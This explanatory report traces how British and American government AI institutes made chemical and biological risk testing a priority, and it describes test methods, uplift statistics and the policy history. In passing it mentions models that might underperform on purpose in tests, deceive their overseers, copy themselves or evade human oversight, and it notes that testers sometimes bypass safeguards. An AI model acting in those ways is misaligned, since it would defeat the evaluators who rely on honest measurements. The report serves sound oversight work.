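# How chemical and biological testing became a central mission of government AI safety institutes

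## What the institutes are and what a chemical or biological test of an AI model measures

The British and American governments each run an institute that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (the UK institute), and America's is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (the US institute). Both date from 2023 and mainly study frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Both asked early on whether such a model could help someone cause harm with chemistry or biology, and chem-bio testing is the attempt to answer that question by measurement.

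Both bodies have changed their names, and documents from different years use different ones:

| Body | Name | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Foundation Model Taskforce | 2023, until September |
| UK institute | Frontier AI Taskforce | September to November 2023 |
| UK institute | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to 14 February 2025 |
| UK institute | AI Security Institute | since 14 February 2025 |
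| US institute | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to 3 June 2025 |
| US institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 3 June 2025 to autumn 2026 |
| US institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | since autumn 2026 |

The date of the last change is the hardest to establish. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) covers the presidential order that made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the official American term for AI. NIST, the institute's parent agency, then used the new name in a notice about safety guidance, which TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* dates to mid-October 2026.

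### Status and powers

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to its website. It cannot compel anyone to do anything. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), said that it would not be a regulator, that information-sharing would be voluntary, and that it would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The paper also said the institute would not declare any system "safe". The institute later gave a scientific reason for this in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which said the science of testing was too new for a test result to serve as a certificate.

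The US institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce. Its duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It does not license models or approve their release. Congress has enacted no broad regulatory authority over AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes, and bills to write the institute into statute have not become law. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but it had not released the framework by September,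 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Both institutes therefore need developers' consent to see a model before its release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported in June that the US institute has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release, and that earlier agreements had been renegotiated. Open-weight models can be tested without private access once they are released, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. This is how the US institute could assess GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

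The US institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an AP story of 8 November 2026. That puts the UK budget near $80 million. The think tank IFP puts the US institute's operating budget at $15 million, which would narrow the gap. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors one of the bills, thinks the US institute needs close to $100 million a year, FedScoop reports in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

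Staffing is also less stable at the US institute. AP calls it tiny and reports departures, while the UK institute has described its own evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. The US institute's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, a successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two former officials told AP that a White House office had recently asked the institute's officials to report to it informally. The institute has also stopped publishing its findings on particular models; a June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) addressed reports that it had been ordered to stop. It still issues guidance on methods, including NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft dated 24 November.

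### Who might gain from a model

Someone who wants to do harm with a chemical or a pathogen may lack knowledge of the subject, a workable plan, or the practised judgement needed to work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Chem-bio testing addresses the concern that a model could provide what the person lacks. The UK institute therefore tests whether models can give instructions, coach a user and troubleshoot. It chose this field partly because the harm could be very large.

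How much a model adds depends on the user's expertise. A novice might gain basic competence, because the model explains what textbooks assume readers already know and catches beginners' mistakes. An expert might work faster or find an option they would have missed alone. The AI Security Institute similarly distinguishes between two kinds of ability that should trigger action, those that would remove existing barriers for malicious actors and those that would open new ways of causing harm.

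Testers have to design a test differently depending on whether they are concerned about novices or experts. For novices, the questions should be ones a novice would ask, and the UK institute suggests taking them from recorded sessions with inexperienced users. Testers should then compare the results with what other non-experts can do. For experts, they have to compare the results with an expert baseline, which is the score of qualified specialists on the same test. A model could help one of these groups a great deal and the other hardly at all, so a statement that it "helps with biology" is not very informative.

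### Four kinds of test

The cheapest method is a set of automated questions. The tester gives the model short, mostly open-ended questions, and a second language model marks the answers against a scheme written by subject experts. The UK's AI Security Institute calibrates this automatic marker against scores from human experts. The method covers many topics in a few days and shows what a model can state correctly. However, it does not resemble the way people use a model, and the marking can be wrong, so the institute warns against basing strong claims on automated tests alone. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, another draft from the US institute, says that consistent methods are "only beginning to emerge".

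In red teaming, specialists interact with the model directly to look for dangerous abilities or for weaknesses in its safeguards, the protections a developer adds so that the model refuses or blocks harmful requests. They may work through the fixed steps of a scenario or start from a broad goal and see how far the model gets. Unlike a fixed list of questions, specialists can follow up on a vague answer and notice a plausible error. But expert time is scarce, and testers usually run each scenario only once. A more serious problem, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) stress in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, is that red teamers tend to stop once harmful content appears and rarely check what the same person could have found with a web search.

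In an agent test, the model does the task itself. The tester uses software to give it tools, such as a file system or internet access, and sets it a job with many steps. The UK institute uses this method heavily for cyber security, where the model must find a hidden string of text in a target computer and success is easy to score. Agent tests show whether a model can complete a piece of work and recover from its mistakes without human guidance. In chemistry and biology, they mostly cover work done on a computer, unless the tools include an automated laboratory. It remains an open question whether short, narrow tasks or long, realistic ones are more informative.

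A human uplift study compares people who have the model with people who do not. Researchers usually assign volunteers to the two groups at random and give both the same task, so that a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the model. This is the only one of the four methods that directly measures what a person gains. It is also slow and expensive, and the task has to be a harmless stand-in for the real concern. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The interviewees described problems that drug trials rarely have: the developer may update the model halfway through, the comparison group is hard to define when ordinary software already includes AI, and volunteers differ widely in how well they use a chatbot.

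The UK institute plans to use the methods in order of the resources they need, starting with automated tests. A worrying result would lead to one or two weeks of closer work with some red teaming, and a large jump in ability would lead to several weeks of full red teaming and perhaps a human uplift study. The institute describes this as an ideal that it is still working towards. The plan depends on the automated tests detecting worrying abilities, and how reliably they do so is not yet known.

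### Uplift, with a worked example

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with existing tools such as internet search. In a hypothetical study, 100 volunteers each try to assemble a working radio from a box of parts. Fifty can use only internet search, and the other fifty can also use an AI model. Ten people in the search group succeed, compared with 15 in the model group.

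The success rate was 20% without the model and 30% with it, so people with the model succeeded 1.5 times as often. The difference is 10 percentage points, or ten more working radios for every hundred people.

Both numbers are useful. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparison between tasks with different scoring. But a rise from two successes in a thousand to three in a thousand also gives a ratio of 1.5, even though the model has added only one success per thousand people. The ratio is also undefined when nobody in the search group succeeds, because it requires dividing by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the model may have made possible something that was impossible before. In a small group, the lack of successes may also be luck. If the true success rate were 2%, a group of fifty would have no successes more than a third of the time.

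Luck is the trouble with the radio study as well. Suppose the model made no difference at all and everyone had a one-in-four chance of success. Two groups of fifty would still end up five or more successes apart in about three studies out of ten. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, which starts from the standard error of the difference:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{50} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 0.086$$

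The range within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 10 points is about −7 to +27 points, and the corresponding ratio ranges from roughly 0.75 to 3. The result is therefore consistent with anything from the model slightly hindering people to it tripling their success.

Settling the matter would take a much larger study. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting an effect that matters, which means nearly 500 people in each group if the true rise is from 20% to 30%. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, six of them on biology, had a median of 110 participants, about the size of the radio example. Studies of that size can detect a large effect but can easily miss a moderate one, so a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the model gave no help. The US institute is still working out good practice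 for these studies, and NIST is taking comments on its draft uplift guidance until 22 February 2027.

### From a test score to a real risk

If a model beats qualified specialists on a written biology test, the result is evidence that it can answer questions of that kind, but does not by itself show that an attack has become more likely.

The score does not measure whether the user knows what to ask, can spot the wrong answers and can act on the right ones. It also does not compare the model with search. If the same facts are easy to find online, a model with a perfect score may provide very little uplift. The Congressional Research Service points out that a biological design from an AI model may not work, and that someone has to make and test it to find out. The person also needs materials, which governments can make harder to get. Since 5 November 2026, American policy has required recipients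 of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check customers and orders. If the person cannot complete one necessary step, the chance of success is zero, however much the model helps with the others.

Test results may also differ from what the public can get from a model. Testers sometimes bypass a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, while the released product may refuse an ordinary user's request. How much this difference matters depends on how hard the safeguards are to break, which must be tested separately.

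Human uplift studies close part of this gap because they include the user and the comparison with search. But they still rely on a harmless substitute task, and somebody has to show that success at the substitute predicts success at the dangerous task. The AI Security Institute says that evaluators cannot turn test results into assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling, meaning an account of how a given ability could lead to actual harm. Such modelling needs information about attackers and their methods, much of it secret, which is one argument for having governments do the work.

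A low score does not prove that a model is safe, either. Better prompts, extra training or access to software tools can reveal abilities that a quick test missed, and a model might in principle underperform on purpose. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that tests run on small computing budgets can also understate what a model can do, as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported. The warning concerned cyber attacks, but it could well apply to long computer-based tasks in biology, where a model also does better with more attempts and more time.

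## Why the UK chose chemistry and biology, 2023 to early 2024

The UK institute settled on chemistry and biology between June 2023 and February 2024 but did not publish its criteria until later in 2024. People close to the work were talking about biological weapons well before the institute had a list of priorities. The order of the documents therefore helps to separate the original reasons from those given later.

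### The Taskforce and its advisory board

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and his technology secretary announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million of public money. The taskforce's research team became the AI Safety Institute that November. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government listed two tasks the taskforce had besides safety research: finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. Both stayed with the technology secretary's department.

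Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, became chair of the Taskforce in June. In TIME's *Ian Hogarth*, a profile from before the November summit, he called the £100 million the largest investment any state had made in AI safety. The department he joined employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. Also in June, several large AI companies promised the government early access to their models, which the Taskforce needed to test unreleased systems.

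Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on the Taskforce, told TalkTV in June that the near-term risks of AI were "actually pretty scary", and gave new recipes for biological weapons and large-scale cyber attacks as examples. The interview led to stories such as The Independent's *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser*. Clifford later said that headlines of this kind did not reflect his views, according to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*. He had also told TalkTV that the focus should be on learning how to control the models. The interview is good evidence that someone close to the Taskforce was pairing biology with cyber three months before the Taskforce did so in print, but not that he wanted testing to concentrate on those two risks.

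Cyber and biological risks appeared together again on 7 September, when the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report and took its new name. Hogarth wrote that a system approaching human ability at writing software could increase cyber threats, and that one better at modelling biology could "escalate biosecurity threats". He used these examples to argue that a neutral third party should test models, since companies would otherwise be marking their own homework. Sunak used the same phrase in a 2026 interview, quoted in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and added that the marking was "the job of democratic institutions". This argument supports government testing in general and would apply equally to tests for bias or fraud.

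Hogarth's report also announced an advisory board of seven, three of them national security officials:

- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency
- Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security
- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security

The other four were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the GP Helen Stokes-Lampard, and Clifford as vice-chair. Hogarth said the security members were included because a number of the risks from frontier systems "touch areas of national security".

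The taskforce's new name also suggested a focus on severe threats. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* quotes the definition of frontier models that came with the name in September: highly capable models whose dangerous abilities could be "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". A team with that remit would naturally look first at weapons and attacks. The definition lasted only a few weeks, and by October the government had adopted a simpler one based on capability alone.

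### The evidence in autumn 2023

The government set out its public case in October in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper sorts risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and puts biological and chemical weapons under misuse, alongside cyber attacks and disinformation. Chemistry had been absent from Hogarth's September report, but *Frontier AI* groups it with biology under "dual use science", meaning research that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The institute has treated the two as one subject ever since and does not distinguish between them in its stated reasons.

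Officials said that existing models could tailor scientific knowledge to the user and help to design laboratory experiments or work out why they had failed. Models could do more when connected to specialised software or laboratory robots. But officials also said that experts disagreed about the size of the risk, that the effect of current systems on chemical and biological security was "still limited", and that significant barriers to new laboratory work remained. They conceded that it was unclear whether models added anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies did not yet control for this.

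The published sources were also thin. Six of the sixteen footnotes in the passage cite a single report that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, had not yet published. Even the statement that experts disagreed rested on that report, so readers could not check who disagreed or why.

The government had more evidence than this. The Government Office for Science says it drew on more than 50 experts between April and September for a companion paper. That autumn the government also published a risk paper containing previously classified information, a decision Hogarth (2024) described as unusual in *AI Safety Institute*. He did not say which parts had been classified. The private case may have been stronger than the public one, but outsiders had no way to judge.

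The summit on 1 and 2 November did little to strengthen it. The Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne chaired the one roundtable on misuse, "including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity". According to the session summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), GPT-4 and equivalent models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to carry out attacks, including cyber attacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons. Participants expected the risk to grow as models improved.

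Other sessions reached different conclusions about existing systems. The loss-of-control roundtable concluded that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human oversight. The roundtable on society described known frontier AI as an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality. These are chairs' summaries of a day's discussion, not research findings. Still, if the government had ranked risks by how strongly participants spoke about models already in use, it would have put societal harm first.

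Some of the early scepticism was about AI risk in general. Paul Scully, the minister for technology and the digital economy, told a conference in June that people who talked only about a "Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good AI was already doing, such as mapping proteins for medical research. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, welcomed the institute, hoping it would bring hard data to a field "rife with wild speculations and methodologically dubious studies". Neither man singled out chemistry or biology, but LeCun's complaint about methods fits what officials had admitted about web search.

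The government treated uncertainty as a reason to measure the risks, and its October paper concludes that they need further research regardless of how likely they are. In the second progress report, published on 30 October, Hogarth wrote that he expected a few companies to finish training models in the first half of 2024 that could bring another significant jump in ability, and he wanted independent tests in place to keep pace (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). A year later, the institute's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, made the case for measurement more bluntly in *Our First Year*, writing that if people were concerned about what powerful models might do, "let's measure that risk".

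This is a good reason not to wait for better evidence before testing, because tests produce that evidence, and even a test that finds nothing is useful. It is a weaker reason to give chemistry and biology priority, because it also supports measuring mass persuasion or loss of control, for which the evidence in 2023 was also incomplete. The institute needed some further reason to put chemistry and biology near the front.

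### From four areas to two workstreams

At the Bletchley summit, nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next generation of models before and after release, which gave the new institute models to test. To continue the Taskforce's work, the government promised to fund the institute at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided that the institute could show it still needed the money.

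The founding paper of November 2023 gives surprisingly little detail about weapons. A box lists four areas that early tests would "likely cover", and biological or chemical science is one of several items in the first. In his report of 5 February 2024, Hogarth announced that testing of unreleased models had begun and gave a revised list.

| November 2023 | February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities: cyber-crime, biological or chemical science, persuasion, large-scale disinformation, weapons acquisition | Misuse: chemical and biological capabilities; cyber offence |
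| Societal impacts | Societal impacts |
| System safety and security | Safeguards |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems |

Almost all of the change is in the first row, where five examples of misuse became two workstreams. Persuasion had also appeared under societal impacts in November, and the institute continued that work there by testing whether models could manipulate people's beliefs. Large-scale disinformation was no longer listed by name. The other three areas remained under new names. In the same report, Hogarth announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the work on societal impacts.

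Chem-bio testing was one of two workstreams in one of the four areas on the February list, and Hogarth did not say how staff or money were divided between them. The list is therefore not evidence that the institute had become mainly a weapons-testing body, but it shows that the institute had decided what to leave out of its work on misuse.

Hogarth gave his reason only briefly, saying that the two workstreams "have been identified as containing risks that pose significant large-scale harm". He did not say who had identified them, or why persuasion and disinformation did not meet the same standard.

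### The reasons the institute gave

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gave a fuller account later in 2024. In it, the AI Security Institute described a "general heuristic" for choosing what to test. It looked for critical risks with the greatest potential for harm, areas where government had special expertise, and work that would not duplicate efforts elsewhere. These are the institute's documented reasons, but they cover all four areas of testing, and the institute wrote them down after it had made the choice.

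Of the criteria, potential for harm best explains the result. It ranks risks by how bad an outcome could be, whereas expected harm multiplies the size of the outcome by its probability. Suppose an event would kill a million people and has a one-in-100,000 chance of happening in any year. Its expected toll is ten deaths a year, lower than that of an everyday hazard that reliably kills fifty a year. But the rare event ranks far higher by potential for harm.

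Ranking risks by their worst case is reasonable in some ways. Nobody in 2023 could reliably estimate how likely each harm was, and a society can learn from a series of small accidents in a way it can't from a catastrophe. But the ranking is not very sensitive to evidence. An institute that uses it will put biological weapons near the top on almost any set of facts, including the limited ones available in October 2023. This is probably why the qualifications in the government's own paper did so little to change the priority.

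The institute also wrote that the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a research review chaired by Bengio, was helping it decide which risks counted as critical. The report may have helped with later decisions, but it came out in May 2024, too late to explain the February list.

The case for government expertise goes back to the founding paper, which states more strongly that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security" because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. Ilott and Leung later wrote similarly that the institute concentrated on "the gravest of risks which are the sober responsibility of governments".

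Taken literally, the founding paper's claim is too strong. A company or a university can learn something by testing a model on published biology. The institute itself relied on outsiders to build its tests, and had more than 20 partner organisations by February 2024. Secret knowledge matters more later, in risk modelling, where the government has an advantage that others cannot easily copy. The claim is sound if it means that only governments can complete the assessment. It applies equally well to cyber attacks, which is consistent with the February list, where they appear beside chemistry and biology.

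Avoiding duplication is the hardest criterion to reconcile with the choice of chemistry and biology. According to the founding paper, only a few private organisations were testing the most advanced models, and most of this testing took place inside the top AI companies. If any of it concerned biology, a government test would repeat it to some degree. The institute had a reasonable answer: outsiders could not verify what the companies found. An independent check is valuable because it repeats the companies' work. But that reasoning applies to nearly any test a company ran on its own model, so the criterion would exclude very little.

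### Explanations the institute did not give

The advisory board's membership helps to explain why the institute favoured national security subjects, but not why biology was one of them. Security officials held three of the seven seats, which made secret information easier to reach. Any claim that they steered the institute towards weapons is an inference, and the timing counts against a simple version of it. Clifford was already pairing biology with cyber attacks in June, before the board existed, and in September Hogarth gave the security risks as the reason for appointing the officials. GCHQ specialises in communications and cyber security, and none of the seven members was there as a specialist in biological weapons.

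The backgrounds of the early staff explain the choice even less. The researchers whom Hogarth named in September worked on machine learning, and others came from DeepMind, Microsoft and organisations concerned with keeping advanced AI under human control. Leung, who joined in October, had led work at OpenAI on the governance of advanced AI, with a focus on regulation and safety protocols. These backgrounds would have suggested an emphasis on loss of control. Ilott had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, which may have made him take biological threats more seriously, but neither he nor Hogarth gave this as a reason.

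A better-supported inference is that the institute chose a subject in which it could start quickly. The Taskforce had eight weeks between its first progress report and the summit, too little time to build expertise from nothing. In September it was already working with a team at the research organisation RAND, and by late October its partners included the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Hogarth described the network as expert in AI risk "across biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour". In his reports, he did not say what RAND or the developers had tested in biology by then, so it is unclear how far the Taskforce borrowed its agenda from them. If it did, building on existing work was in tension with the later criterion of avoiding duplication.

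However, the same explanation would fit deceptive behaviour. Apollo Research, which studies whether models might deceive their overseers, became a partner that October. ARC Evals, another partner, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Outside expertise was therefore also available for loss of control, which the institute kept on its list.

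The institute may also have chosen chemistry and biology partly because AI capabilities in these fields are easier to measure. Recognised experts can supply a baseline, and ministers can easily understand a comparison with specialists. By contrast, the founding paper describes the effects of integrating AI into society as "diffuse and hard-to-measure" and leaves ways of measuring them to future research. The institute had promised to replace speculation with data, and had 23 technical researchers to do this in early 2024, so it had good reason to prefer subjects with clear answers.

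The institute did not list ease of measurement among its criteria, so this explanation is also an inference. Ease of measurement may have made chemistry and biology more attractive than disinformation, but it would not have put them ahead of cyber security, which is even easier to measure. Another difficulty is that in biology testers can measure only the least worrying part, because they have to rely on harmless substitutes.

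Finally, an uncontroversial subject had clear advantages for a new body that depended on the goodwill of companies and wanted other countries to follow it. Almost nobody defends biological weapons, so testing whether a model will help someone with a pathogen avoids the disputes that come with testing for political bias or disinformation, where a government has to say which opinions are biased and which claims are false. Loss of control was also contentious. The October paper calls it a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and reports that many experts thought it very unlikely.

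The agreement covered only how terrible an attack would be, not whether AI made one more likely. The institute and its leaders did not cite it as a reason for their choice, so the political explanation is also an inference. Some later evidence suggests that the subject was acceptable to other governments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to Ilott and Leung, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain abilities without appropriate protections, and the negotiated text included offensive abilities relating to chemical and biological weapons. It also included the ability to evade human oversight, so by then governments could agree on wording about a disputed risk as well.

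## How the US institute was given the same task, 2023 to 2024

The US institute ended up with much the same subjects as the UK institute, but most of them came from the White House. President Joe Biden set the institute's direction in an executive order in October 2023 and, in far more detail, in a national security memorandum a year later. Between the two, the institute drafted guidance on misuse, made its first agreements with developers and asked outside scientists how to assess specialised models in chemistry and biology.

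### A small institute in a standards agency

The Biden administration announced the institute at the start of November 2023, in the week of the Bletchley summit, and housed it at NIST. NIST is a measurement agency and knows how to judge whether a test is reliable and repeatable, which is a large part of what chem-bio testing needs. Knowledge of weapons, and of the people who might try to make them, was mostly in the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and in the intelligence agencies.

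Congress made up to $10 million available to the institute in March 2024, a fraction of the British Taskforce's funding. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from a White House economic policy job in February 2024. Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on managing AI risk, became chief technology officer. In April, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the British Taskforce's advisory board, became head of AI safety. None of the three specialized in chemical or biological weapons.

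### What the 2023 order asked for

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. The order (Federal Register, 2023) assigns the relevant tasks to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, and its provisions on testing do not name the institute. NIST had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to start work on guidance and benchmarks for measuring AI capabilities that could cause harm, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". It also had to write guidelines for developers to follow when red-teaming their own models. These provisions required NIST to work out how models should be tested for biological risk, but did not require it to test companies' models itself.

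The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave as examples making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception.

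Companies building these models had to report their red-team results to the government. Until NIST's guidelines were ready, the reports had to include the results of any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Officials were evidently thinking about specialised biological models as well as chatbots.

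Chemistry was less prominent in NIST's share of the work. Its benchmark task mentions only biosecurity, whereas the Department of Energy had to develop tools to evaluate whether a model's output might pose nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats. Biden also asked Homeland Security for a report on how AI could add to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons threats, and asked the Defense Department for a study by the National Academies, according to CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*. In 2023, NIST was therefore one of several agencies assigned work on the subject, and was responsible for testing methods.

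### From guidance to access

The institute published its draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, on 26 July 2024, the deadline Biden had set. The draft's recommendations were voluntary. It advised developers to anticipate how a model might be misused, measure that risk, protect the model from theft, and release it only once the risk was under control. It also advised them to watch for misuse after release and be open about what they found.

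A month later, on 29 August 2024, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which it would receive major new models before and after their release. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute also promised joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and said it would work closely with the UK institute to give both companies feedback. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that the agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding. The UK institute had announced its first tests of unreleased models more than six months earlier.

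The announcement refers only to "a range of risk areas" and does not mention biology or chemistry. So the agreements explain how the institute got models to test, but not why it tested whether those models could help someone with weapons.

### Advice on specialised models

On 4 October 2024 the institute issued a request for information, NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), about a different kind of model, one that helps to analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. The category includes biological AI models such as protein design tools, tools for designing small molecules, and automated platforms for experiments. These models are harder to test by question and answer because many of them produce a sequence or a structure rather than a written answer that an expert could mark.

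The institute's questions fell into five groups:

- how to assess what such models could do in the wrong hands
- how to reduce misuse, for example by managing training data or securing a model's weights (its trained parameters)
- what risks arise when models work together or run an automated laboratory
- whether the models strengthen or weaken existing protections, such as the screening of DNA orders
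- what further research and cooperation the field needs, and what national AI safety institutes could contribute

Many of the questions were basic. The institute asked which tests already existed, whether one method could work across different kinds of model, and what made better tests hard to develop. Such requests tend to be broad so that anyone can answer, but the questions still suggest that the institute had little to build on in this area less than three weeks before Biden gave it a leading role in chem-bio testing.

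The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) dealt only with biological models. The Center, which works on pandemics and biological weapons, warned that the institute's definition included many models that could never cause large-scale harm. It proposed concentrating on models whose developers claimed a worrying capability, models trained on highly sensitive biological data, and models trained with more computing power than the 2023 order's threshold for biological models. The Center described that threshold as the current frontier for biological models and said the government would have to keep revising it.

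Its main advice on priorities was to test first for capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, since neither developers nor testers had the resources to check every potentially harmful ability. This is close to the UK institute's heuristic of starting with the greatest potential for harm, and it has the same weakness, which is that it largely leaves out probability. The advice would also give chemical risks lower priority, because toxic chemicals do not spread from person to person.

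The Center wanted the institute to develop a standard set of tests for dangerous capabilities, ways to check whether protections work, and tools for detecting sensitive data in a training set. It also recommended a forum where government, industry and biosecurity experts could share information, and rules on who may access the weights of risky models.

One of its examples shows how a test might work without questions and answers. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, trained one version without data related to potentially concerning viruses and compared it with a version trained with that data. They checked this safeguard with a standard benchmark for viral proteins, normally used to measure scientific performance. The version without the data did worse on the benchmark but not unduly worse on other proteins.

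Reusing benchmarks in this way takes little effort, and the Center recommended it for other models that generate proteins or genomes. But the Center acknowledged that a test showing a model is useful for designing vaccines may also show that it would be useful to an attacker. Someone still has to decide who may use the model and under what conditions.

Other respondents approached the problem more generally. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) likewise stressed that knowledge used to develop vaccines could also help someone engineer toxins or weapons. CSET's *RFI Response* pointed the institute to a toolkit on the ways pathogens and toxins cause harm and what policymakers can do about each.

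### The National Security Memorandum

Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024, as his executive order had required. The memorandum, titled *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), covers subjects from computing infrastructure to visas, and section 3.3 deals with testing.

The section made Commerce, acting through the institute, the government's main point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing before and after release. It also required Commerce to build a lasting capability to lead unclassified testing of frontier models on the government's behalf. The tests were to cover cyber security, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy and other risks as appropriate. The clause expressly excluded nuclear risk, which it assigned to the Department of Energy.

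Under the same clause, unclassified tests should address, "as appropriate", risks to human rights and civil liberties, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The clause sets no date for this, but the institute did have a deadline for guidance on societal risks, including the use of models to harass or impersonate people.

A later clause gave the institute 180 days to pursue preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests had to assess whether a model could help with cyber attacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious actions autonomously, or automate the making of other models with these abilities. The institute would share the results, and any suitable protections, with the developer and the president's national security adviser. But the institute only had to "pursue" testing, "subject to private sector cooperation",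 so it could comply even if every developer refused.

The wording about weapons had also changed since 2023. The order's definition covered lowering barriers for non-experts, while the memorandum's criterion is whether a model could "accelerate development", which could also apply to a skilled team. The institute therefore had grounds to compare models with an expert baseline as well as a novice one.

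Within the same 180 days, the institute had to issue guidance for developers, including on how to measure a model's potential contribution to biological and chemical weapons. If any agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute was responsible for telling the developer. It also had to report to the president at least once a year on its findings, whether protections had worked, and whether the test methods were good enough.

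The rest of the section covers classified testing and work by other agencies. These are the dated tasks, counting from the day Biden signed:

| Due | Responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Develop rapid classified tests for cyber threats |
| 21 February 2025 | Energy | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 22 April 2025 | US institute | Pursue tests of two or more frontier models; issue guidance; develop or recommend benchmarks of general ability |
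| 22 April 2025 | Energy | Complete first nuclear and radiological evaluations of a frontier model |
| 22 April 2025 | National Science Foundation | Seek to bring researchers and publishers together on standards for publishing biological and chemical models |
| 22 May 2025 | Energy, Homeland Security and US institute | Write a roadmap for classified chem-bio tests |
| 21 June 2025 | Defense, Health, Energy and others | Support the use of AI to improve biosafety and biosecurity |
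| 21 July 2025 | US institute | Send the president its first report |
| 21 July 2025 | Energy | Send the president its first nuclear assessment; set up a pilot project for classified chem-bio tests |
| 17 April 2026 | White House offices | Develop guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

### Why the work was divided

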